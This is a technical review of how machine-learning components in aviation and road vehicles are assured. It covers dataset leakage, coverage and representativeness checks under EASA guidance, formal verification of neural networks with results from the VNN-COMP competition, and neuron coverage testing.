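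Video frames in the test set can be nearly identical to frames in the training set, even when no frame is in both. Suppose developers put a random 20% of the frames from a set of recordings into the test set and train on the rest. For any test frame, there is only a 4% chance that the frames just before and after it are both in the test set too. In the other 96% of cases, the model has trained on a picture taken a tenth of a second earlier or later, so the test partly measures memorization. To prevent this, developers can assign each whole recording to one set or the other. To support a claim that the model works at new airports, they have to keep all the recordings from some airports out of training.

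Leakage can also occur when a photograph is in the training set and a copy with artificial fog is in the test set, or when developers rescale all the data using the highest and lowest values in the whole collection, including the test images. In Hawkins's example, the developers set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. A reviewer would want to know whether they kept all photographs of the same physical sign in the same set.

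EASA would tolerate a stated proportion of overlap between the training and test data in low-criticality applications. If a model has a true miss rate of 10% but gets every shared image right, its measured miss rate would be 9.5% if 5% of the test images were shared, and 5% if half were.

A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. When a model fails the test, developers correct the data or the settings and try again, and each round fits their choices more closely to the test images. EASA warns that they may then need a new, independent test set. Many carmakers work in a permanent loop of this kind, which Abbaspour and colleagues call a data flywheel. Vehicles in service flag mistakes, labellers correct them, and developers retrain and redeploy the model. This improves the model, but the flagged images used for training have to stay out of the next test. A dated log of every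 test run lets a reviewer see how often the developers looked at the results.

### Completeness and representativeness

Under DM-07, the datasets are then verified against the requirements. The draft aviation standard ED-324 calls for tracing in both directions between the ODD and the data, according to *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024). Tracing from the ODD to the data reveals conditions that have no images, and tracing back reveals images that fall outside the ODD.

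Completeness is hard to check because conditions combine. Suppose the ODD of a runway detector has six conditions (distance, sun height, visibility, rain, runway surface and camera angle), and developers divide each into five ranges. Each image then falls into one of $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible combinations. There are only 375 pairs of ranges from different conditions, because there are 15 ways to choose two of the six conditions and each choice gives $5 \times 5$ pairs.

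| What the dataset must contain | Number | Fewest images that could contain them all |
|---|---|---|
| Every single range | 30 | 5 |
| Every pair of ranges | 375 | 25 |
| Every group of three ranges | 2,500 | 125 |
| Every full combination | 15,625 | 15,625 |

Checking each range separately is a weak test because a dataset can include haze and low sun without a single image of low sun in haze. Pairwise coverage detects this gap by requiring every such pair to appear at least once. It also needs few images, since each image contains 15 pairs and 25 well-chosen images can contain all 375.

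But those 25 images would contain only 500 of the 2,500 groups of three. Low sun, a wet runway and a long distance might together hide the markings in glare, and the dataset could include every pair of these conditions without including all three together. In Hawkins's example, the people who built the verification set asked experts which combinations were hard for human drivers or earlier automated vehicles. They therefore added images such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light, a combination of three conditions that a pairwise check would not have required.

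Covering every combination of conditions quickly becomes unrealistic as the number of conditions grows. Hawkins's detector has six conditions with three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, the total is 74,304, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations cannot occur, such as strong sun glare in thick fog, but the rest still need far more than one image each to support a claim about performance.

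Representativeness concerns proportions instead. With the runway detector's expected mix of 90% clear weather, 1% haze and 9% rain, a representative set of 1,000 images has about 900, 10 and 90 of each. Suppose a reviewer counts 930, 2 and 68. One of the statistical tests that EASA suggests, the chi-square test, adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

$$\frac{(930-900)^2}{900} + \frac{(2-10)^2}{10} + \frac{(68-90)^2}{90} \approx 12.8.$$

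With three categories, chance alone produces a value this high less than twice in 1,000 cases, so the reviewer can conclude that the proportions are wrong. Like most such tests, this one assumes that the images are independent, so several hundred frames from one rainy approach would make its result misleading.

The two properties conflict. A representative set of 10,000 images contains only 100 with haze, and even if the detector makes no errors on those, developers can claim only that its failure rate in haze is below about 3%. If they added hazy images until these made up half the set, the detector's 1% failure rate in haze would raise its overall rate on the test set to about 0.5%, some 25 times the 0.02% expected in service. Developers can solve this by collecting enough images of each condition, calculating a separate failure rate for each, and weighting the rates by how often the conditions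 occur.

No list of conditions describes everything in an image. EASA points out that nobody can codify all the possible backgrounds. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that a network for detecting aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included the Robinson R66 helicopter, whose rotor mounting has a similar triangular shape. A table of weather, light and distance would not have revealed the problem, because it would have no column for triangular objects.

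### Exhaustive coverage in a high-dimensional domain

EASA suggests dividing the ODD into small boxes and counting the data points in each, but leaves developers to decide how small to make the boxes and how to keep their number manageable. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for this. Engineers first merge related conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain, where they can. They then identify which of the remaining conditions depend on each other, use physical laws to exclude combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divide the rest into boxes, making them smaller where safety is more sensitive. Coverage is the share of these boxes that contain at least one data point, and the target is 100%.

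Stefani and colleagues tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, a research system that gives pilots instructions to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five inputs are the height difference, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous instruction to the pilot. Dividing these into ranges gives 55,296,000 combinations. The other aircraft always flew level in the recorded scenarios, so they reduced its vertical speed to a single value. They did the same with the previous instruction, reasoning that it does not describe the geometry of the encounter. That left 192,000 combinations.

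Physics then removed more. The pilot's aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and the study counts a vertical gap of less than 100 feet as a conflict. With $\tau$ seconds to go, a conflict is possible only if the height difference in feet is at most

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau),$$

where 1,500 feet is the limit of the ODD. Ten seconds before the closest point, for example, aircraft more than about 630 feet apart vertically cannot come into conflict. Stefani and colleagues also excluded encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations.

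The existing dataset had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. It covered another 4,454 that the rules had excluded, so more than two thirds of the combinations it covered were ones that mattered less. The developers of the earlier simulations had not aimed for coverage, but the result shows that a large dataset can still be far from complete. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

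Stefani and colleagues write that the reduction keeps all safety-relevant combinations, but this holds only for the scenarios they considered. Most of the reduction came from assuming that the other aircraft flies level and ignoring the previous instruction, so even 100% coverage would not show whether the data include cases where the other aircraft climbs. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is also questionable, since a faulty instruction could send them back towards each other. A reviewer should examine the reasons for each exclusion as closely as the final percentage. The procedure remains untried in domains with many more conditions, such as camera images.

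### Filling gaps with synthetic data

Developers can fill some gaps with synthetic data, made by altering real images or generating new ones. Abbaspour and colleagues mention Adver-City, a simulated dataset that recreates dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds intense glare and heavy fog. Collecting many such scenes on real roads would be unsafe.

Hawkins's developers had too few images with heavy rain. They used generative AI to add rain and glare, and simple mathematical models to add fog. They used random checks to confirm that the AI-generated images were relevant and accurate. Their detector met its required score up to a haze setting of 0.5. To support a claim about fog with this result, they would have to show what visibility in metres that setting corresponds to.

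A synthetic image can look real to a person but still differ from real images in ways that affect a network. If the same software produces the rain in both the training and the test images, the detector may learn to handle only that software's rain. Reviewers can ask for separate results on real and synthetic images, and compare them for conditions where both exist. If the detector does much better in synthetic light rain than in real light rain, its score in synthetic heavy rain is weak evidence of how well it would do in real heavy rain.

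EASA prefers real data for the test set, with synthetic data as a supplement, for instance at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which are networks that approximate a more detailed physical model. Their test data may come entirely from the detailed model, because developers want to measure how closely the surrogate matches it.

### What EASA's research project found

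To find out which methods work in practice, EASA commissioned a two-year study from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Their results appear in EASA's *MLEAP* report of May 2024. The team worked on three tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft surfaces in photographs, and helping drones avoid collisions.

To study completeness and representativeness, the team identified more than fifteen factors that influence the result and reviewed over 80 sources. They tested the most promising methods on small datasets, then on larger familiar ones, and finally on the aviation tasks. One method, principal component analysis, compresses many measurements into two or three so that engineers can plot the data and look for empty areas. Another calculates each sample's entropy, a rough measure of its complexity, to find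 regions that may need more data. Others compare samples between the training and test sets.

None of the methods was enough by itself. Most did not measure completeness or representativeness directly, none could isolate individual factors, and all needed expert interpretation. They gave some useful results for tabular and image data but nothing useful for speech data. The team recommends using the ODD to specify the data in advance, and the trained model's errors to find what data is still missing. An authority therefore cannot expect a single completeness score from a developer, and two competent experts may disagree about the same dataset.

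The project also examined generalisation bounds, mathematical limits on how much worse a model will perform on new data than on its training data. EASA's objective LM-04 asks developers to provide one. A classical bound for a training set of $N$ examples, which holds with probability $1-\delta$, is

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $d$ measures how flexible the type of model is and grows with the number of weights. With a million images and $d$ equal to one million, the formula guarantees only that the error rate will rise by less than 83 percentage points. Reducing this to one point would take about 124 billion images. The team obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks, using various formulas, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive.

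Developers can avoid the problem by using a bound that depends on the test set alone. For any fixed model, the error rate on $n$ independent test images is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true rate, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the 26,400 images that Pai calls for, this is about one percentage point at 99% confidence, however many weights the network has. EASA mentions bounds of this type as an interim solution and notes that they require a large test set. They also hold only if the test images are independent, come from the same conditions as in service, and played no part in development, which is what the data review is meant to establish.

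### Can clean data make a model safe?

A faultless dataset does not guarantee a safe model, as critics of data-centred assurance point out. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce networks that behave differently. EASA therefore has a separate objective for the stability of the learning algorithm. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. Their method counts a combination as covered once a single scenario falls within it, whether or not the network responded correctly. They also note that inputs which are far apart in the ODD may have almost the same internal representation in the network, so data spread evenly across the conditions does not necessarily cover what the network has learned evenly.

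A data review is needed to interpret a test score, though it cannot show that the model is right. A miss rate of 10%, for example, is evidence only if the labels are correct, the test images are new to the model and the test conditions match those in service.

Reviewing the test data is easier to justify than reviewing the training data. A model trained on poor data can still be shown to work on a sound test set, but good training data cannot make up for a flawed test. The draft ED-324 reflects this by stating that, for low-criticality applications, developers should demonstrate the quality of at least the test dataset. For the most critical functions, however, it is impractical to collect a test set large enough to demonstrate the required failure rate, so reviewers also need evidence from the training data and the network itself.

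## Proving properties of a neural network from its weights

No matter how many images developers test, they learn little for certain about how the network handles the rest. Formal verification checks a whole set of inputs at once. An engineer gives a program called a verifier the network's frozen weights, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. The verifier then proves that every input in the set leads to an acceptable output, finds a counterexample (an input that leads to an unacceptable output), or runs out of time.

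Transport engineers already know such proofs from conventional software. In 2011, RTCA published DO-333, a formal methods supplement to DO-178C. For neural networks, Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) note that EASA's guidance and the aviation standards groups advocate using formal methods during training and to check the version that runs on board. Fink, an engineer at CERN, reports that ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends them for high-risk systems.

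### Writing the property as a formula

The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change the answer. Take a network that calculates a score for each type of traffic sign and picks the highest. It is locally robust at a photograph $x$ if

$$f_c(x') > f_k(x') \;\text{ for all } k \neq c \text{ and all } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

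Here $x'$ is any altered version of the photograph, $f_k(x')$ is the network's score for class $k$, and $c$ is the correct class. The term $\|x'-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that the engineer allows. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/255, each value may rise or fall by one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Even if the values change only in whole steps, the photograph has up to $3^{3072}$ altered versions, a number with 1,466 digits.

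Many networks output a quantity instead of a class. For these, Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, uses the condition

$$\max_{Z \in \Omega}\; \max_i\; \max\bigl(f_i(Z) - u_i(X),\; l_i(X) - f_i(Z)\bigr) \le 0.$$

$\Omega$ is the set of inputs around $X$, for example all inputs within 5% of it, and $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lower and upper limits for output $i$. The inner expression is positive when any output is outside its limits, so the property holds if the expression is zero or below for every input in $\Omega$.

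Terms vary between fields. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, Collins Aerospace, 2023) uses "stability" for a network's response to small disturbances around training points, and "robustness" for its response near the boundary of the ODD. A supplier's proof of "robustness" may therefore concern either property.

### A proof by hand

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough to verify on paper. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and let the output be

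$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

The property to prove is $y \le 1.5$.

The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity through the network. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit outputs something between 0 and 1. So does the second, and their sum $y$ therefore lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this does not prove the property. But $y$ could reach 2 only if $x_1$ exceeded $x_2$ by 1 while $x_2$ exceeded $x_1$ by 1, which is impossible. Interval bounds don't rule this case out because they are calculated for each unit separately.

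Branch and bound divides the problem into cases and calculates bounds for each. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs $x_1 - x_2$, so $y$ lies between 0 and 1. If $x_1 < x_2$, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs $x_2 - x_1$, so the bounds are the same. The two cases cover every input, which proves the property. If the property were $y \le 0.5$, the search would find a counterexample such as $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, where $y = 1$.

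One split is enough here because the two units always receive opposite numbers. In general, every unit whose sum could be either positive or negative can double the number of cases. Ten such units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Units whose sums keep the same sign over the whole input set need no split, which is why a network is much easier to verify over a small input set than a large one.

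A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving both ranges in the example produces four boxes, and interval bounds show that $y \le 1$ in each. Splitting works well for a network with five inputs, where halving every range gives 32 boxes, but not for one that takes a photograph with thousands of pixel values.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the straight line $(z+1)/2$. Putting this line in place of both units gives

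$$y \le \frac{(x_1 - x_2) + 1}{2} + \frac{(x_2 - x_1) + 1}{2} = 1.$$

The inputs cancel, so the proof needs no split. This method, called linear bound propagation, keeps each bound as a formula in the inputs, which preserves the connections between units. However, the line only approximates the unit's output. At $z = 0$ it gives 0.5, while the unit outputs 0. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so deep networks usually need splits as well.

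### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Much of the history of this subject involves ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems designed to succeed the equipment that airliners carry today. The designers of ACAS Xu, the version for drones, calculated the best advice for every situation in advance and stored it in tables. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw tables at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after being shrunk by a factor of about 180, the table for horizontal manoeuvres exceeds 2 gigabytes, while the latest GE Aerospace flight management computers have 512 megabytes of memory.

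Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table. A set of 45 of these networks became the standard test case. Each has 300 ReLU units in six layers, about 13,000 weights, and five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. Each output is a score for one piece of advice, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict", and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

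In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which Christensen and colleagues describe as the first solver of its type for deep networks. It checks a property by searching for a counterexample, which is an allowed input that produces a forbidden output. It describes the counterexample with linear equations and inequalities, along with the ReLU rule for each unit, and looks for numbers that satisfy them all. When the numbers break a ReLU rule, it repairs them, and it splits the unit into two cases only if the repairs keep failing. If no case has a solution, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

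The researchers wrote ten properties. One requires that when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. The same group later checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

These queries are now routine. In VNN-COMP 2026, an annual contest between verifiers, three tools answered all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, record 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. They also show how much the splitting contributes, since a deliberately simple entrant that used linear bounds without any splits completed only 54 of the 139 proofs.

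A counterexample can mean that the network is faulty or that someone wrote the property too strictly, and engineers have to examine it to tell which. Cofer describes such an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. The network always turned the aircraft away from another one within 2,750 metres flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. This behaviour was unintended. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021), an earlier study of two other Boeing systems, also used a verifier to find the conditions in which the systems could operate safely and counterexamples outside those conditions.

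### How large a network verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition had 13 entrants and 3,373 queries in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch and bound. It resolved 3,164 queries, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the networks.

| Network | Weights | Inputs that vary | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
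|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 15 minutes | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Bearing life estimator | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 minutes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
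| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The result for VGG-16 shows that size alone no longer rules out a proof, although in 2023 Durand and colleagues dismissed formal verifiers as slow and limited to small, simple networks. Size matters less than how many units can change sign over the input set and how close the network comes to breaking the property. Some of the VGG-16 queries alter a single pixel. The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth as many weights as VGG-16, but their arithmetic is more complicated than that of ReLU layers, and α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their queries unsettled. Another set of queries in the competition uses networks that researchers rewrote to be harder to verify while computing exactly the same function.

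The overall 94% does not predict how well a verifier will do on a new runway detector, because researchers propose the benchmarks and the entrants vote on which ones belong in the main track. The researchers who proposed the vision transformer benchmark removed queries that a simple method could already prove, which makes it look harder than average. The 94% also cannot be compared with results from earlier years, because the tests change. The main track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, whereas *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks.

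Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it loses some accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include six such networks. With $\varepsilon$ at 2/255, the best of those for small photographs classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the classification would stay correct under every permitted change for only 66.0% of them. Enlarging a network can make it more accurate but harder to verify. A wider version classified 85.4% of the images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove this robustness for only 60.3%, partly because 14% of its queries were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds, compared with 7% for the narrower network.

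### What EASA and Collins Aerospace verified

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried these methods on an industrial product in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a joint report of April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the network estimates how much longer the mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. The network takes a time series of sensor readings as input. Collins built it in three sizes.

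Collins also published the networks and their properties as a competition benchmark, which shows what the requirements look like in practice:

- If between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%, the estimate must stay within set limits.
- If readings shift steadily in one direction, by 5% to 20%, the estimate must respond in the expected direction.
- If the inputs lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in a corresponding range.

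Requirements like the first two should hold for every input, but checking all possible combinations of several hundred inputs was infeasible. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2023) describes how the Collins team replaced each general requirement with many local ones, one for each point in the test dataset, and wrote them as linear constraints. The team then combined abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes interval bounds and can prove a property, with simulations that search for counterexamples. Seven entrants in the 2026 competition settled all 62 queries on these networks.

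The 17 counterexamples among them are useful because each is a specific set of readings that an engineer can examine. The 45 proofs are harder to turn into a general claim because each covers only a small region around one test point. For the first type of property, at most 16 of the several hundred inputs vary within that region. Kirov and colleagues leave calculating how closely the local properties approximate the general requirement to future work. Until someone does that, the value of the proofs depends on how well the test points were chosen. The ForMuLA team made only a modest check of that choice. According to Stefani and colleagues, the team compared mission patterns with operating environments and judged by eye whether the data covered the combinations.

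EASA concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of its learning assurance objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

In a presentation hosted by MathWorks, Collins engineers describe a method that covers the whole input space of networks with few inputs. They divide the space into regions and try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one, using smaller regions where necessary. If they succeed everywhere, the generalisation error is guaranteed to stay below that threshold, whereas test data gives only statistical bounds. The method requires a known function to compare the network with, so it suits surrogate models. It could be applied to a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance, the running example in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates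 for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*.

### Cameras, fog and fallen trees

In camera images, the changes that endanger a vehicle are seldom small changes to each pixel. Durand and colleagues object that pixel noise can represent sensor faults but not differences in brightness, saturation or scale. They chose statistical black-box testing for their own landing system instead.

Engineers can write some of these changes as formulas. A uniform haze, for instance, turns each pixel value $x_i$ into

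$$x_i' = t\,x_i + (1-t)\,A,$$

where $t$ is the share of light that gets through and $A$ is the brightness of the haze. If $t$ may lie anywhere between 0.7 and 1, the set of hazy images has only one free number, however many pixels there are. An engineer can add the formula to the network as an extra first layer and verify the two together. But real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so an accurate formula needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows. For a fallen tree, no one has a formula that covers every shape, position and lighting. Durand and colleagues consider existing methods for such changes potentially impractical, because they require either a full model of how images form or changes to the training.

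Researchers who verify a taxiing controller use a second network to generate images of the taxiway from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier treats the image generator and the controller as a single network with these four inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 properties, each of which requires the controller's output to stay close to a simple linear formula. A similar benchmark for driving combines a generator that produces an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance with a network that estimates the distance from the image. The winner found 12 counterexamples and 8 proofs in 21 queries on that benchmark.

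This approach replaces an unmanageable number of pixels with a few meaningful quantities, but the proofs cover only images the generator can produce. If it has never learned to produce wet tarmac, the proofs do not cover wet tarmac. Someone must also show separately that the generated images resemble real ones closely enough.

Another benchmark uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to calculate how the image changes when the camera moves. The verifiers did well, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples in 100 queries. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and a camera on a train or lorry vibrates far more.

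Results for road signs and object detection are mixed even with plain pixel noise. The traffic sign classifiers store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory, and two of the three recognise more than 95% of German signs. The 45 properties to be proved cover three photographs for each classifier and allow changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps. No entrant proved any of them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. Nine photographs are too few for a general verdict, but they show that a classifier can be highly accurate without being locally robust.

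α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties of a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, which takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. Each property requires at least one of the detector's boxes to keep finding the same object with sufficient confidence. Collins contributed a network with a much larger input of 1.2 million values, about as many as in a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. The tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties, so they did not have to prove any property at that size.

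### When the installed model differs from the verified one

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it for the vehicle's hardware. To save memory, they may store the weights with fewer digits or remove some weights entirely. Suppose conversion changes the weight on $x_1$ in the first unit of the two-unit network from 1 to 1.02. With $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the output is now 1.02, so the proof that $y \le 1$ no longer applies to the installed network. The bound $y \le 1.5$ still holds because it left a margin.

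Small differences arise even without compression. Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in another order can give a slightly different total. Mathematical proofs often assume exact arithmetic. Before 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a tiny amount, so a tool that proved a property and a tool that refuted it could both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers began requiring the input of a counterexample to satisfy the specification exactly, though the output may still miss it by up to 0.0001 without a penalty.

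Tools can still disagree on borderline cases. For 50 queries on an adaptive cruise control network, α,β-CROWN was credited with 34 proofs, and two other tools were credited with 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, tools must have been credited with both a proof and a counterexample for at least one query, probably because of the allowance for rounding.

A margin protects against differences of this size. If the installed model's scores never differ from the verified model's by more than $\eta$, engineers need to prove only that

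$$f_c(x') - f_k(x') > 2\eta.$$

Even in the worst case, where the correct class's score falls by $\eta$ and its rival's rises by $\eta$, the correct class still has the higher score. Running both versions on the test images gives an estimate of $\eta$, but only for those images. To be certain, engineers have to prove that the limit holds for every input in the set, which requires a verification query about two networks at once. The competition's new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express such queries, unlike its predecessor.

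Engineers can also verify the converted network directly, as in the traffic sign benchmark, where the low-precision weights are part of the model under test. This removes the gap left by conversion, and some verifiers also account for rounding. PyRAT came third in 2026, and its developers state that its proofs account for rounding when the tool runs on an ordinary processor. Suppliers will need some way to address these differences, because the draft aviation standard that Cofer outlines ends with a step to show that the implementation preserves the trained model's properties, and a proof for the training version alone does not show this.

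### Errors in the verifier itself

Verifiers are complicated programs and contain bugs. Eight of the 13 entrants in 2026 gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. One early-stage tool did so 955 times because of a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such results, and α,β-CROWN had one.

A false proof is more dangerous than a false counterexample because it is harder to check. Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it and seeing that the output is acceptable. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal false proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.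 The score alone is not enough to determine whether its result on the vision transformers is a real advance or a bug.

The organisers use two benchmarks to catch such errors. One contains hidden counterexamples, and the other consists of logic puzzles with known answers, rewritten as networks. They also hope to eventually require a written proof with each positive result, so that a separate program can check every step. An authority would then rely on a much smaller checker instead of a large verifier, and it would matter less who wrote the verifier or how. Two researchers had the AI system Claude Code write the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months. The tool settled 3,108 queries without a recorded error.

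### How far a proof supports a safety claim

A correct proof covers only the property that someone specified. A network that outputs "no obstacle" for every image is robust, because no change to the input changes its output. Engineers need to prove other properties, or run ordinary tests, to show that the output is right. In 2026 the competition added 50 queries about whether ACAS Xu networks respond monotonically to their inputs, which the original ten properties had not covered. The tools found counterexamples for all 50.

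Ideally, the property to be proved would specify the correct output for every input. ACAS Xu comes close, because the original table specifies the right advice for each situation. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier project that divided a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box. The system uses the table in any box where the verifiers could not confirm agreement. Christensen and colleagues check more situations in their own version, but only at individual grid points, so they have no proof for situations between those points.

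Correct advice at every moment does not guarantee safety, which also depends on how the aircraft or car moves in response. Some tools can analyse a network together with the vehicle it controls. CORA, another entrant in the competition, can check, for example, that a car keeps a safe distance over a period of time.

The value of a proof for a failure rate depends on how much of the ODD it covers. In Pai's formula, the failure probability is the sum of $\Pr(x)$ over all inputs that the model gets wrong. If engineers prove that the output is right throughout a region $R$, no input in $R$ contributes to that sum, and

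$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \Pr(x \notin R).$$

For a network with five inputs, $R$ might be the entire ODD. The model's own errors would then add nothing to the failure rate, and demonstrating a rate of $10^{-9}$ would not require billions of hours of testing. For a camera, $R$ might consist of small neighbourhoods around 10,000 test photographs. The next frame will almost certainly not match any of these photographs to within a brightness step at every pixel, so the proofs barely change the limit. They can still reveal weak points, and developers have good reason to investigate a detector that fails under tiny changes, if necessary with explanation methods.

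Cofer sets a similar limit. He considers approval up to Level A possible for networks with a small number of well-defined numerical inputs, provided that developers follow a full learning assurance process and justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour, for instance by formal proof. He does not expect complex vision networks to meet those objectives yet. For many of the simple tasks, engineers already have conventional alternatives and use a network mainly to save memory or computing time. Machine learning offers the most benefit in perception tasks, which are also the hardest to verify.

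## Examining what a trained network has learned

When a neural network that processes camera images is too complex for useful proofs, an assessor can inspect its inner workings for signs that it works as intended. The main danger is shortcut learning, in which a network learns a pattern that gives right answers on the available data but has no causal connection with the task. Ordinary testing will not reveal a shortcut if the test images contain the same pattern as the training images.

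End-to-end planners for self-driving cars are networks that turn camera images directly into a path for the car. Researchers often score them in open loop, by comparing the planned path with the one a human driver took in a recording. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which removing the perception input left these scores almost unchanged. The planners also received the car's own speed and recent movement, which is enough to predict a few seconds of driving on a straight road. Newer benchmarks try to prevent planners from scoring well without perception. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), NAVSIM leaves out scenes that a planner could solve by holding its speed. A planner without perception that did well on the older nuScenes recordings fails on Bench2Drive, another new benchmark.

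### Does higher neuron coverage find more faults?

Since one photograph can execute all of a network's code, *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. The assessor runs a set of test images $T$, records the activations and gets back a single percentage. A neuron counts as covered if its activation $a_n(x)$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one image:

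$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of neurons with } \max_{x \in T} a_n(x) > t}{\text{number of neurons}}.$$

Neuron coverage is harder to satisfy than code coverage. In the DeepXplore experiments, a few inputs achieved 100% code coverage but less than 34% neuron coverage. However, neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which the same activations yield 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

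They also tested whether raising coverage exposes more errors, using eight networks, two of which steer a car from images of the road ahead. They made adversarial images by adding small changes to ordinary ones, calculated to cause errors, and adjusted the method so that it also activated more neurons. This produced 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of errors found, and 33 showed a negative one. In 44, higher coverage was also correlated with less natural images. The experiment covered only adversarial errors, so it does not show whether coverage helps to find everyday ones, such as missing a cyclist in the rain. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated a different study, adding a larger model and higher-resolution images, and confirmed that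 generating tests to raise coverage is less effective than directly calculating changes that cause errors.

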